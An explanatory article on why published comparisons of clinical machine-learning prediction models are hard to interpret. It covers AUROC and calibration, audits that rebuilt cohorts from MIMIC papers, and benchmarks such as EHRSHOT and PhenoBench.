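# Comparing machine-learning models for clinical prediction: why published results are hard to interpret and what a fair comparison requires

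## Clinical prediction models and what a comparison between them measures

A clinical prediction model is a rule or algorithm that uses a patient's data to estimate the probability of a health outcome. The outcome may already be present, as when a model estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, or it may occur later, such as death in hospital, sepsis or readmission. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses one name for both kinds of model and notes that developers who used to rely on regression increasingly use more flexible machine-learning algorithms.

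Many of these models use the electronic health record (EHR), the data that a hospital or clinic stores on a patient. Some of this data is structured, such as diagnoses, laboratory results, drugs and vital signs. The rest is free text, mostly notes by doctors and nurses. Hospitals rarely share these records, so much research uses MIMIC, a family of public, de-identified databases from one Boston hospital. According to *Research Topics and Trends in MIMIC‐IV*, the current version covers patients admitted between 2008 and 2019.

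Hundreds of papers compare prediction models, and most report that a new model beats an older one. The meaning of this claim depends on a series of small decisions, which are easiest to see with a single patient.

### One patient, one prediction

*Multitask Learning and Benchmarking with Clinical Time Series Data* (Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues, 2017) sets out rules for predicting whether an intensive care patient will die in hospital. The prediction time is the moment at which the model must predict, using only data recorded before it, and the rules set it at 48 hours after admission. If a patient enters intensive care at 2 p.m. on Monday, the model must predict at 2 p.m. on Wednesday and can't use a blood result that arrives an hour later. Monitors, nurses and the laboratory add thousands of entries to the patient's record over those two days, but the model may use only 17 variables,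 including heart rate, blood pressure and blood glucose.

A patient's readings come at irregular times, so Harutyunyan and colleagues arrange them on a regular time grid for some of their models. If an interval has two heart rates, they keep the later one. If it has none, they fill the gap with the previous value, or with a preset "normal" value if there is no previous one. A separate marker shows whether each entry is real or filled in.

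The model then produces a number, say 0.30. Eight days later she dies on the ward, so her label is 1. The label is the recorded outcome that researchers train the model to predict and score it against. This task counts only deaths before discharge, so her label would have been 0 if she had gone home and died there a week later. If she had died after 40 hours, the study would have excluded her, because it drops stays shorter than 48 hours. It also drops children and any admission with more than one intensive-care stay. The remaining 21,139 stays make up the cohort, and 13.23% of them ended in death.

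The quality of a model's predicted probabilities can be judged only over many patients. *Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records* (Rajkomar, Oren and colleagues, 2018) describes a woman with metastatic breast cancer who died ten days after admission. At 24 hours after admission, a neural network had put her risk of dying in hospital at 19.9%, and an older warning score had put it at 9.3%. The higher estimate looks better in hindsight, but a model that assigned every patient a 99% risk would look better still in her case, and it would be useless.

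### The kinds of model

The oldest models are clinical scores, in which a nurse or doctor gives points for each abnormal reading and adds them up. The Apgar score for newborns dates from 1952 and the Simplified Acute Physiology Score for the seriously ill from 1984. Their designers kept the inputs few so that staff could do the sum by hand. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which the Royal College of Physicians developed to identify hospital patients who are getting worse, works the same way, and its rules are public. *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* contrasts it with the Epic Deterioration Index, which recalculates a patient's risk every 15 minutes. Epic, the record-software company that produces the index, has not made its inner workings public.

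Logistic regression replaces hand-set points with weights that a computer fits to data from past patients. It multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results and a constant to get a total, z, and converts z into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The inputs must be a fixed list of numbers, so someone must first summarize two days of readings in one row of a table. Harutyunyan and colleagues computed six statistics, such as the minimum and the mean, for each of the 17 variables over seven periods of the stay, which makes 714 inputs.

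Gradient-boosted trees take the same sort of table. A decision tree is a short chain of yes-or-no splits (systolic pressure below 90? age over 75?) that ends in a number. The method fits one small tree, fits another to the errors that remain, and repeats this, often for hundreds of trees, adding up their results. It can pick up thresholds and combinations of inputs that a weighted sum misses unless someone adds them by hand. The name covers a wide range of models, though. In *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI*, Pollet and McDermott (2026) tested one version on a fairly small set of hand-picked inputs and another on nearly six million.

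A neural network trained for one task can work directly from the sequence of readings. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), a common choice in the 2010s, processes the stay interval by interval and carries forward a set of numbers that summarises the earlier intervals. Its weights typically start out random and are learned only from that task's labelled patients. Some newer models also do without the grid of time intervals. *The Taxonomies, Training, and Applications of Event Stream Modelling* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews models that treat each record as a list of dated events and so need no filled-in values.

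EHR foundation models are neural networks pretrained on a much larger body of patients' coded histories. Developers can do this without outcome labels, for example by having the network predict the next event in a history. They then adapt the network to a particular prediction, either by training a small classifier on top of the frozen network or by adjusting ("fine-tuning") the network itself. One example, CLMBR-T, has 141 million parameters and was pretrained on the records of 2.57 million patients.

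Large language models are trained on general text, so a patient's record must be converted to text before they can use it. Gupta, Delaney and Russo (2026), in *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks*, replace each code with its description in words, add the measured value and the time since the previous event, and cut the text off at the prediction time. They train the language model further on these histories, and a small classifier turns its internal state at the end of the text into a probability. One can also ask a language model for a prediction without further training. *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026) found that this approach ranked cancer patients about as well as logistic regression trained on hundreds of labelled records, and in some cases over a thousand, for each type of cancer. Ranking patients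 well is a separate ability from giving them trustworthy probabilities, so *MedJev* (2026) evaluates the two separately.

The categories overlap in practice. Hospitals use eCARTv5 as an early warning score, alongside NEWS, but the arithmetic inside it is gradient-boosted trees.

### Ranking and calibration

The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome scores higher than one without it. Take six patients. Three died, and the model had given them risks of 0.80, 0.40 and 0.15. Three lived, and had risks of 0.50, 0.10 and 0.05. Matching every death with every survivor gives nine pairs:

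| | Lived, 0.50 | Lived, 0.10 | Lived, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Died, 0.80** | right | right | right |
| **Died, 0.40** | wrong | right | right |
| **Died, 0.15** | wrong | right | right |

In seven of the nine pairs, the patient who died had the higher predicted risk, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. A tie would count as half a pair. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a model that ranks every patient who died above every survivor gets 1.

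The AUROC depends heavily on the cohort's case mix, which is its mix of sick and well patients and of easy and hard cases. Replacing the very ill survivor, whose predicted risk was 0.50, with a healthier one at 0.02 would put all nine pairs in the right order and raise the AUROC to 1 without any change to the model.

The AUROC depends only on the order of the predicted risks, not on their size. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a cancer model whose probabilities are all divided by 100. Its AUROC would stay the same, but a woman almost certain to have cancer would now be given a risk below 1% and advised against the surgery she needs. The model would have lost its calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. When a model is well calibrated, about 10% of the patients given a 10% risk go on to have the outcome. The crudest check of calibration compares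 the expected and observed totals. The six risks above add up to 2.0 expected deaths, and three patients died. That difference could easily be due to chance in six patients, but the same ratio in six thousand would be a serious fault.

Papers also report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which for random guessing equals the outcome's frequency, and net benefit, which weighs missed cases against false alarms.

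### What lies behind a gap between two scores

NEWS is a fixed points chart, so differences in its AUROC between studies can't come from retraining or tuning. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) reported an AUROC of 0.829 for NEWS and 0.895 for the machine-learning model eCARTv5 in the Yale New Haven hospitals. On the patients of *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, both were lower, at 0.766 for NEWS and 0.834 for eCARTv5. The lead of eCARTv5 on shared patients was therefore similar in the two studies, at 0.066 and 0.068. Comparing the eCARTv5 figure from its development study (0.834) with the NEWS figure from Yale (0.829) would wrongly suggest that machine learning adds almost nothing to a points chart.

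The gap between two published scores depends partly on the patients as well as the models' merit. Even within the Yale study, which used one outcome definition and one scoring method, the AUROC of NEWS ranged from 0.784 on one hospital campus to 0.870 on another. Seemingly technical choices can also change which patients are included. When *Early prediction of mortality upon intensive care unit admission* moved the prediction time from admission to 24 hours later, the death rate among the test patients rose from 7% to 17.4% because those who had already died or left were excluded.

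Studies may define the same outcome differently. "Mortality" can mean death in the intensive care unit, before discharge, within 30 days or within a year. Inputs also differ. One team uses 24 hours of data and another uses 48, some include clinical notes, and some include information that would not yet be available when the prediction is made (data leakage). Results also depend on tuning, the search for good settings such as the number of trees. If researchers spend three months tuning their own model and an afternoon tuning its rival, the comparison partly measures the difference in effort.

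Two studies can both report AUROC but compute it differently. When a task requires a new prediction every hour, AUROC can be computed over all the hourly predictions, as Harutyunyan and colleagues did for patients whose condition was rapidly deteriorating, or over one randomly chosen moment per hospital stay, as Edelson and colleagues did. Long stays count far more under the hourly method. Finally, models' scores can differ by chance. In the six-patient example, ranking a single pair differently changes the AUROC by 0.11. Real test sets are much larger, but even with 3,236 test stays in the mortality task of Harutyunyan and colleagues, most differences between models were too small to distinguish from chance.

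Nobody can subtract the effects of these factors afterwards, because they interact. For example, longer records may help a neural network more than they help a points chart. A head-to-head comparison avoids this problem by testing the models on the same patients, labels and measures, with the same information available and comparable effort spent on each. Rajkomar and colleagues did part of this in 2018. They judged direct comparison with earlier studies difficult because designs, cohorts and outcome definitions varied, so they rebuilt older scores on their own data. Apart from chance, any difference that remains in a head-to-head comparison reflects the models' merit, but only on those patients and for that outcome.

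A benchmark extends the idea to teams that never work together. Bellamy, Beam and Celi (2020), in *Evaluating Progress on Machine Learning for Longitudinal Electronic Healthcare Data*, define it as a public dataset with a fixed split into training and test data, together with clearly defined prediction tasks and measures chosen in advance. They complain that the word is used loosely, particularly for an ordinary logistic regression included as a point of reference. Such a model is better called a baseline.

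### Comparing methods and comparing finished models

A head-to-head test can still measure the wrong thing. A researcher who invents an algorithm wants to know whether it learns better than existing ones from the same data. A hospital choosing between two products wants to know which one, exactly as delivered, will serve its own patients better.

*The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* (Luo and Barber, 2024) precisely distinguishes an algorithm's error from a fitted model's error. Training an algorithm on n patients produces one fitted model, with some expected error on future patients. Training it on a different n patients would produce a slightly different model with a slightly different error. The algorithm's error is the average over all the training sets that might have been drawn. A fitted model's error is easy to measure with enough patients who were not used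 to train it, but the algorithm's error is hard to measure. Luo and Barber prove that if one can only run an algorithm and observe the results, no test can reveal much about its average performance unless the available data are many times larger than n. A hospital with 20,000 stays that sets aside 5,000 for testing can form only three separate training sets of 5,000. Papers often overlook this problem and conclude that "logistic regression performs well" from one fitted model and one test set.

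The two questions also differ in which faults matter. *On Evaluating Methods vs. Evaluating Models* (Salaudeen, Dorner and Hase, 2025) argues that comparing methods requires only a correct ranking. A distortion that affects every method equally therefore does little harm. If the records miss one death in ten, all the scores may suffer, but the ranking may well survive. A hospital needs to know the model's actual performance, including how many alerts it will produce per day, how many will be false, and whether a stated 20% risk means 20% on its wards. Koyejo, in *Compass and certificate*, cites an example from image recognition in which researchers built a new test set for a well-known benchmark. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the models barely changed. Koyejo adds that the order can also change, for instance when some developers train towards the test and others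 do not.

Pollet and McDermott compared methods by rebuilding 12 models and training them on the same data, and they say that clinically meaningful tasks remain essential for questions about deployment. Edelson and colleagues compared finished models, six warning scores as hospitals would actually use them. Hospitals can learn something about eCARTv5 and the Epic index from that comparison, but very little about whether boosted trees learn better than whatever Epic uses, because the two products were also trained on different data.

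Pretraining makes it harder to tell whether a comparison measures a model's design or the data it learned from. In experiments by Gupta and colleagues, the gradient-boosted trees learned only from the MIMIC-IV training patients, while CLMBR-T had already been pretrained on 2.57 million patients from elsewhere. CLMBR-T may therefore perform better because of its design or the extra patients, or worse because only 79.4% of the recorded events had a counterpart among the codes it accepts. Comparing the designs would require pretraining every candidate on the same records. A hospital can ignore this problem, because it gets the benefit of the extra patients with the model.

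## Checking whether published results can be compared

Most readers find prediction models in separate papers, without a direct comparison. Abstracts rarely show whether two papers used comparable patients, outcomes and inputs, so the reader has to check the methods and sometimes the data. Two audits of the MIMIC literature, from 2017 and 2020, made these checks on a large scale, and anyone can apply the same ones to a pair of papers.

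### Rebuilding the cohorts of 28 papers

Johnson, Pollard and Mark (2017), in *Reproducibility in critical care*, searched 328 studies that used MIMIC, and some of the works these cited, for models that predict death. They excluded papers that used bedside waveforms, gave no AUROC or had selection rules too complex to follow, which left 28 papers with 38 experiments. For each experiment, they used the written description to extract the patients from MIMIC-III (the version before MIMIC-IV) and compared the result with the published numbers.

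They also trained two models of their own, logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees, on every rebuilt cohort. The inputs were simple, mostly the first, last, lowest and highest values of each vital sign and the first and last values of each laboratory test. They did not tune either model.

In half of the experiments, the rebuilt cohort was at least 25% larger or smaller than the published one. The largest gap was 11,767 patients, for a 2015 paper by Ghassemi and colleagues. The table shows that experiment and three others, by Grnarova and colleagues (2016), Ghassemi and colleagues (2014) and Che and colleagues (2016). In the last three columns, the published figure comes first and the rebuilt one second. The rebuilt AUROC is that of the boosted trees.

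| Experiment | Outcome | Data used | Stated selection | Patients | Death rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grnarova 2016 | Death in hospital | Entire stay | Adults with only one hospital admission | 31,244 / 29,572 | 13.82% / 12.49% | 0.963 / 0.982 |
| Ghassemi 2015 | Death in hospital | 24 hours | Adults with more than 6 notes and 100 words | 10,202 / 21,969 | not given / 13.51% | 0.812 / 0.878 |
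| Ghassemi 2014 | Death within a year of discharge | 12 hours | Adults with more than 100 words of notes | 19,308 / 28,172 | 3.34% / 29.75% | 0.743 / 0.845 |
| Che 2016 | Death in hospital | 48 hours | Ready-made set from a 2012 competition | 4,000 / 4,000 | 13.85% / 14.35% | 0.842 / 0.846 |

Grnarova's model has a much higher published AUROC (0.963) than Che's (0.842), but its high score is probably due more to the time window of the data than to the model. Grnarova and colleagues used data from the entire stay, and the last entries before a death often make the outcome obvious. On a rebuilt version of their cohort, untuned logistic regression reached almost 0.98.

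In the one-year experiment, the published death rate is 3.34% and the rebuilt cohort's is 29.75%, a gap too large to come from a small error in age limits or missing data. Johnson and colleagues suspect that the original team left out patients who died in hospital and thought this too obvious to mention. If so, the rebuilt cohort contains thousands of early deaths that the original did not. These deaths are probably easier to predict from the first 12 hours, so the trees' lead of 0.10 is very weak evidence that trees are the better model.

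An auditor should compare the number of deaths as well as the number of patients, because cohorts of similar size can have different outcome labels. The cohort from a 2009 study by Hug and Szolovits was among the most faithfully rebuilt, with 10,696 patients against a published 10,066, because a PhD thesis described it in full. Yet the published death rate for that experiment is 17.0%, and the rebuilt one is 6.35%. The two cohorts may contain mostly the same patients, but their labels almost certainly differ.

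Most of the mismatches seem to come from details that the papers left out. Many did not state the minimum length of stay, the age at which a patient counts as an adult, or what happened to patients who returned to intensive care. Others gave ambiguous rules. "Medical intensive care patients" can mean patients in that unit's beds or patients under the care of its doctors, and these groups differ because some patients are in one unit while another service treats them. "Excluded patients missing data" is also vague, whereas "included patients with at least one heart rate observation" is a rule that someone else can apply.

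Johnson and colleagues caused some of the mismatch themselves. Several of the original papers used MIMIC-II, an older version of the database that takes admission times from a different hospital system, and a few hours' difference can move a patient across a length-of-stay limit. Johnson and colleagues also removed all stays under four hours, even if the original paper had not. They contacted no authors because they wanted to know what a reader could rebuild from the publication alone. The 25% figure therefore measures how hard it is to repeat a study from its text and should not be read as an error rate for the studies.

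### What the rebuilt scores say about the models

The boosted trees matched or beat the best published model in 82% of the experiments, and logistic regression did so in 64%. But the simple models ran on rebuilt cohorts that were often different from the originals and usually larger. They may also have had more information, since Johnson and colleagues included laboratory results from the 24 hours before each time window. And many of the original teams were not trying to predict mortality as accurately as possible, but had built a method for grouping or summarising patients and predicted mortality only as a basic check on it. The comparison therefore can't show that the elaborate models in these papers were a waste of effort.

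Four experiments allow a better test, because they all used the same ready-made set of 4,000 patients from the PhysioNet 2012 Challenge, a public competition. On that set the trees scored 0.846. They beat three of the published models by 0.028, 0.004 and 0.0004, and lost to the other by 0.014. Logistic regression, at 0.827, beat only one of the four. (Even here the match is imperfect: where a paper gave a death rate, it implies 20 fewer deaths than the rebuilt set.)

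The trees' biggest lead, 0.19, was over the result of a paper that used a random sample of adult patients. Johnson and colleagues could draw a sample of the same size, 11,648, but presumably not the same people. The trees' leads were large where the cohorts were uncertain and small where they were nearly fixed, which suggests that much of their apparent advantage came from differences in patients and inputs. The data don't show how much, because only four experiments used the fixed set, and the trees still did better in three of them.

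The audit also includes an early version of the benchmark by Harutyunyan and colleagues, but the two cohorts match less closely than their sizes suggest. The audit lists 42,276 published stays and 45,493 rebuilt ones, a difference of 8%, and the trees score 0.941 against the published 0.863. However, 42,276 is the size of the whole benchmark, and its mortality task uses only the 21,139 stays that lasted at least 48 hours. The selection rules that Johnson and colleagues list for this entry include no such minimum. Their cohort therefore seems to include patients who died before the moment of prediction, which makes the task different and probably easier.

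### Tracing the use of a benchmark

Harutyunyan and colleagues had built their benchmark to make this sort of reconstruction unnecessary. They published code that turns MIMIC-III into ready-made datasets, and they reserved a fixed 15% of patients for testing. The benchmark has four tasks:

- In-hospital mortality: a single prediction, 48 hours after admission. The measure is AUROC.
- Decompensation, meaning rapid deterioration: at every hour from the fourth onwards, will the patient die within the next 24 hours? This gives 3.4 million predictions, of which 2.06% are positive. The measure is again AUROC.
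- Length of stay: at every hour, how much longer will the patient stay? The answer falls into one of ten ranges, from under a day to over two weeks. The measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The version used here penalises a near miss less than a distant one.
- Phenotyping: which of 25 conditions, such as pneumonia or diabetes, did the patient have? The measure is the average of the 25 AUROCs.

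Phenotyping on MIMIC-III classifies records of completed stays rather than forecasting disease, even when a paper reports it as "disease prediction". The diagnosis codes have no timestamps, so nobody can tell when a condition began, and the model uses data from the entire stay.

To find out whether models had improved, Bellamy and colleagues needed many results obtained under identical conditions. They searched 1,127 publications for benchmarks on structured records and found very few that were complete. Another MIMIC-III benchmark, by Purushotham and colleagues (2018), had about 80 citations, but it offered six sets of inputs and eight definitions of mortality. Later papers used different combinations of these, and few of their results overlapped.

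About 190 papers had cited the Harutyunyan benchmark by September 2020, but only 19 of them had tested models with exactly its set-up. Some of the others mentioned the benchmark only as background. Many had used it but changed something, such as the preparation of the data, the division into training and test patients, the definition of a task or the rules for excluding patients. Even one such change can prevent a direct comparison, even if the paper cites the benchmark and uses the same name for the task.

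The number of models in the 2020 audit is uncertain. The introduction gives 178 and the results section 210, with no explanation of the difference. The results section's total consists of 172 models that used the benchmark's default data, 18 that added other data from MIMIC-III and 20 that added data from elsewhere. The last two groups, 38 models in all, therefore had information that the rest lacked, so even models with "exactly the same set-up" did not all use the same data.

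Bellamy and colleagues then averaged the published scores for the most common models. GRU is similar to the LSTM network but simpler, and SAnD is a network that compares all time steps with each other instead of processing them in order. The standard error of each average is in brackets.

| Task and measure | Logistic regression | LSTM | GRU | SAnD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality, AUROC | 0.834 (0.013) | 0.850 (0.007) | 0.847 (0.012) | 0.851 (0.005) |
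| Length of stay, kappa | 0.385 (0.017) | 0.439 (0.007) | 0.386 (one result) | 0.415 (0.014) |
| Phenotyping, mean AUROC | 0.738 (0.002) | 0.770 (0.0005) | 0.767 (0.001) | 0.768 (0.001) |
| Decompensation, AUROC | 0.870 (0.001) | 0.898 (0.003) | 0.897 (0.003) | 0.895 (0.005) |

The neural networks lead by about 0.03 on phenotyping and decompensation. Bellamy and colleagues found no significant difference between the neural networks and logistic regression on mortality and length of stay.

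That seems to contradict Harutyunyan and colleagues, whose LSTM models beat their linear ones on all four tasks. The leads were statistically significant except for three of the six LSTM models on mortality. But they compared the models on the same test patients, while Bellamy and colleagues averaged scores from separate papers. Even the scores for logistic regression on mortality varied widely between those papers, as the large standard error shows, and that variation could easily hide a real lead of 0.016. The table is therefore better evidence that any lead on mortality was small than that there was none.

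Bellamy and colleagues also used the audit to check whether scores had improved over time. For each of the four tasks, they took the best model from each paper and fitted a straight line through the scores. None of the slopes differed significantly from zero over about three years, and replacing AUROC with AUPRC for mortality and decompensation gave the same result. In image recognition, by contrast, the best accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark rose from 50.9% to 88.5% in ten years.

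The line may be flat because the models did not improve or because the tasks leave little room for improvement. Trained doctors' performance gives some idea of what is achievable with medical images, but no such reference exists for predicting who will die. Some of the 19 teams wanted a model that was easier to interpret and were content to match existing scores. A modest upward trend could also go undetected in 19 papers spread over four tasks, with only a few on length of stay. The result is six years old, though Pollet and McDermott still found no consistent lead for newer models in 2026.

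### Why the conditions still differ

Privacy is the usual explanation for why published results are hard to compare, since many teams work on records that nobody else can see. *Reproducibility in machine learning for health research* (McDermott, Wang and colleagues, 2021) compared health research with other fields of machine learning, using 511 conference papers from 2017 to 2019. About 55% of the health papers used public data, against more than 90% in both computer vision and language processing. About 23% of the health papers tested on more than one dataset, against 80% in vision and 58% in language. However, 44% of the health papers reported how much their results varied, for example between random splits of the data, a higher share than in any of the other fields.

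Privacy can't fully explain why researchers share so little, though. All 28 papers in the 2017 audit used a database that other researchers can obtain, but only three shared their code. In the survey by McDermott and colleagues, 21% of health papers shared code, compared with 39% in vision and 48% in language processing. Code contains no patient data, and it provides most of the details that a short methods section leaves out, such as the age or minimum stay the authors used. However, published code sometimes fails to run or omits a step.

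More recent reviews show little sign of improvement. *Using machine learning methods to predict all-cause somatic hospitalizations in adults*, a 2024 review, found public code for 17 of its roughly 117 studies. *Machine and Deep Learning for the Diagnosis, Prognosis, and Treatment*, a 2025 review of work on cervical cancer, found public code for 6 of 153. The three surveys cover different parts of medicine, so the falling percentages don't prove a decline in code sharing. MIMIC researchers have a public repository of shared code and definitions, but open practices remain limited in MIMIC research too, according to *Leveraging MIMIC Datasets for Better Digital Health* (2025).

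Journals and conferences contribute to the problem. Most limit the length of papers, and the description of the cohort is easy to cut. They also tend to favour new methods with better scores. *Position* (2024), a paper in favour of publishing negative results, argues that this preference discourages researchers from re-implementing existing methods and testing them against each other. This is an argument about incentives rather than a measurement, but it fits what Bellamy and colleagues found. A team with a new network has little incentive to keep exactly to someone else's set-up.

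Studies of the same task also differ in the measures they report. In 2026, Zhu and colleagues found that some used AUROC and others AUPRC or other scores, often on private cohorts. They argue that it is often impossible to tell whether a reported lead comes from a better algorithm, the preparation of the data or a favourable measure. The problem extends beyond predicting death. *Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning*, a 2021 review, called a numerical comparison of sepsis studies "a nigh-impossible task" and did not pool their results.

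Pollet and McDermott describe a wider worry that all this research has done little to explain when and why one algorithm works better than another. They cite McDermott's *The (lack of?) Science of Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2025), among others. *ACES* (2024), which presents a tool for extracting cohorts, draws on the same essay to propose a way around the problem of private data. Researchers would share task definitions that software can run, and each hospital would apply them to its own records. This would remove much of the ambiguity that defeated Johnson and colleagues, provided the hospitals store their data in a common format.

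### An audit of two abstracts

Suppose a reader finds the following two abstracts, both invented for this example.

> We present a transformer network that predicts mortality in intensive care. Using the first 24 hours of data from 48,200 adult stays in MIMIC-IV, it reached an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.87 for logistic regression.

> We used gradient-boosted trees to predict death in hospital among 9,400 intensive care patients at our centre who stayed at least 48 hours and had complete laboratory data. Of these, 17% died. With 48 hours of data, the AUROC was 0.86. Code is available on request.

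The network seems to be ahead by 0.05. The reader can check that by looking for the same few facts in both papers, starting with the abstracts:

| | Transformer paper | Boosted-tree paper |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | "Mortality", with no place or period | Death in hospital |
| Patients | Adult stays, no minimum length given | At least 48 hours, complete laboratory data |
| Moment of prediction | 24 hours | 48 hours |
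| Death rate | Not given | 17% |
| Other model on the same patients | Logistic regression, 0.87 | None |
| Data and code | Public data, no mention of code | Private data, code on request |

None of the rows match. The most worrying gap is that the transformer paper gives no minimum stay. If its 48,200 stays include patients who died within 24 hours, the network's input included their final readings, and part of its high AUROC comes from patients who were already clearly dying. If the full text doesn't state a minimum, the reader can extract the adult stays from MIMIC-IV with and without a 24-hour minimum and check which count is closer to 48,200. The number of deaths, if the paper reports it, provides a second check and may also show which definition of "mortality" the paper used.

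Nobody outside the hospital can do the same for the boosted-tree paper, but a reader could ask its authors how many patients they excluded for incomplete laboratory data and how many of those died. Doctors order more tests for patients who worry them, so the remaining 9,400 may be sicker than an ordinary intensive care population, and it may be harder to predict which of them will die. In that case, 0.86 could be a better result than it looks.

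The network's lead of 0.04 over logistic regression still holds after the audit, as long as both models had the same inputs and a similar amount of tuning, but its lead of 0.05 over the boosted trees does not. To find out whether the network or the boosted trees are better, someone would have to train boosted trees on the same MIMIC-IV stays as the network and test both on the same patients.

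## Choosing the prediction tasks

Both abstracts are about predicting death in intensive care, so even a fair test of the two models might show little about how well they would predict sepsis or readmission, or how well they would work for patients on an ordinary ward. A prediction task combines a group of patients, a prediction time, an outcome and a horizon (how far ahead the model predicts), all of which researchers choose before comparing models.

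### Why so many models predict death in intensive care

A task is narrow if it covers one outcome, one type of ward, one hospital and one horizon. An example is the mortality task of Harutyunyan and colleagues, with its single prediction at 48 hours for intensive care patients in Boston. Researchers still use it and the benchmark's other three tasks, for example in *A Domain Incremental Continual Learning Benchmark for ICU Time Series Model Transportability* (2026).

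Death in hospital is a popular prediction task largely because it is convenient. MIMIC has a ready-made marker for it, which *CURA* (2026) uses for one of its five tasks, so researchers don't have to work out from the record which patients count as cases. The available data also encourage this choice, because most public hospital databases come from intensive care. *EHRSHOT* (Wornow, Thapa and colleagues, 2023) compared its own benchmark with 11 earlier ones. Only one of the 11 fully covered patients outside intensive care and emergency departments, and nine had five tasks or fewer. Many reused the same outcomes: death in hospital, a long stay, transfer to intensive care and diagnosis codes.

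This research has had little effect on care so far. A 2025 review, *Contribution of Open Access Databases to Intensive Care Medicine Research*, found that 594 of 1,307 publications based on open intensive care databases used machine learning, but described the use of such models in practice as limited or even absent. The review cites the models' complexity and the difficulty of interpreting them as reasons, and the choice of task is probably another.

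### What a doctor can do with a risk of death

Suppose a model gives an intensive care patient a 40% risk of dying in hospital. The staff already have him on a monitor and know that he is very ill. They can't tell from this number which organ will fail, when, or whether any treatment would help. Ehrmann, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Making machine learning matter to clinicians*, call a model actionable if it improves decisions compared with the clinician's judgement alone. They point out that even a good model may not be actionable, because its prediction may not change which tests a doctor orders, or may concern an outcome that no treatment can alter.

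A predicted risk of death can still guide some decisions. *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that predicts death in hospital from the time of admission. It performed well on past data, at outside hospitals and in live use. The team agreed to use it to discuss the goals of care and involve palliative care earlier. Then someone asked whether it could also help decide who goes to intensive care.

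Sendak and colleagues recall an earlier model meant to help decide which patients with pneumonia needed a hospital bed. It predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. They did die less often, but only because doctors sent them to intensive care and treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the score to decide who could go home might have withheld the treatment that kept these patients alive. A high AUROC would not have exposed the problem, because the low risk was correct for patients who received the usual care.

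Some recent benchmarks take account of this. *Actionwave* (2026) includes a task on predicting death in hospital, but presents it as a test of how well models capture severity, not as a rule for paging staff. For *RealICU* (2026), researchers consulted more than 30 clinicians and settled on four questions: whether the patient is improving, stable or deteriorating, which acute problems need attention, what would help within the next hour, and which actions would be dangerous. These questions are much closer to what a doctor has to decide, but no hospital database stores the answers, so senior intensive care physicians had to supply them.

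### EHRSHOT: 15 tasks from one health system

Wornow and colleagues achieved breadth with less effort by defining many outcomes that software can extract from ordinary records. Their dataset covers 6,739 adult patients of Stanford Medicine, with 41.6 million coded events from all departments. They chose the 15 tasks with advice from clinicians and took earlier benchmarks into account. They mainly wanted to test whether EHR foundation models can learn a new task from a few labelled examples, so variety mattered more than it would for a model built for a single use.

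*EHRSHOT* specifies a prediction time, an outcome and exclusions for each task. The last column gives the number of predictions in the test data, which can include several for the same patient.

| Task | Prediction time | Outcome | Left out | Positive test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long stay | 11:59 p.m. on day of admission | Stay of at least 7 days | Patients discharged the same day | 552 of 2,195 |
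| Transfer to intensive care | 11:59 p.m. on day of admission | Transfer later in the stay | Transfers on day of admission | 85 of 2,037 |
| Readmission | 11:59 p.m. on day of discharge | New admission within 30 days | Readmissions on day of discharge | 260 of 2,189 |
| Five laboratory tests, e.g. for anaemia | Just before the result | Abnormal result | Patients without the test | 783 to 16,003 per task |
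| Six new diagnoses, e.g. lupus | 11:59 p.m. on day of discharge | First diagnosis within a year | Patients who already have the diagnosis | 20 to 172 per task |
| Chest X-ray | 24 hours before the report | Any of 14 findings in the report | Patients without an X-ray report | 6,400 of 9,428 |

Even definitions this careful can be inconsistent. For readmission, the written description puts the prediction on the day of admission, but the accompanying table puts it on the day of discharge. The table is almost certainly right, because the rule about same-day readmissions makes sense only if the prediction comes after discharge. A team that followed the written description would have to predict without most of the data from the stay.

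Several of the 15 tasks also have limitations. A model that predicts a blood result just before it arrives saves a doctor very little time. The diagnosis tasks start from a hospital discharge, so they can't show how well a model would find lupus among people who only visit a clinic. Some outcomes are also very rare. The test data contains 20 positive cases of lupus, from 19 patients, and 21 of coeliac disease, from 13 patients. One model's lead over another on either task could easily depend on a couple of patients.

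Other researchers have since adopted the tasks. For example, *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders* (2025) uses them to test general language models. FoMoH (2025), another benchmark for EHR foundation models, also uses a varied set of clinical tasks.

### PhenoBench: 90 tasks on research volunteers

*PhenoBench* (Sapir, Diament and colleagues, 2026) went much further, defining 90 tasks in 15 areas of medicine from a different kind of data. It uses the Human Phenotype Project, which follows more than 13,000 volunteers who have blood tests and scans, wear glucose sensors and record their sleep at home. Hospital records contain diagnoses and admissions that can serve as outcomes, but a research project mostly produces measurements, so researchers have to decide what to predict and from which data. Sapir and colleagues drew their tasks from earlier studies of the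 same volunteers and from a clinician's list of useful targets.

Each task definition has two parts. The "Task" fixes the target, the eligible people and the timing. A "Track" fixes the permitted inputs, the part of the data used for scoring and the main measure. For HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over recent months, the Task covers 3,970 eligible participants. One Track might allow only age, sex and body mass index, while another adds glucose sensor data or an image of the retina. Two models on the same Track are therefore tested on the same question with the same information. When Sapir and colleagues tested language models on HbA1c, they also withheld two sensor summaries that already come close to estimating HbA1c.

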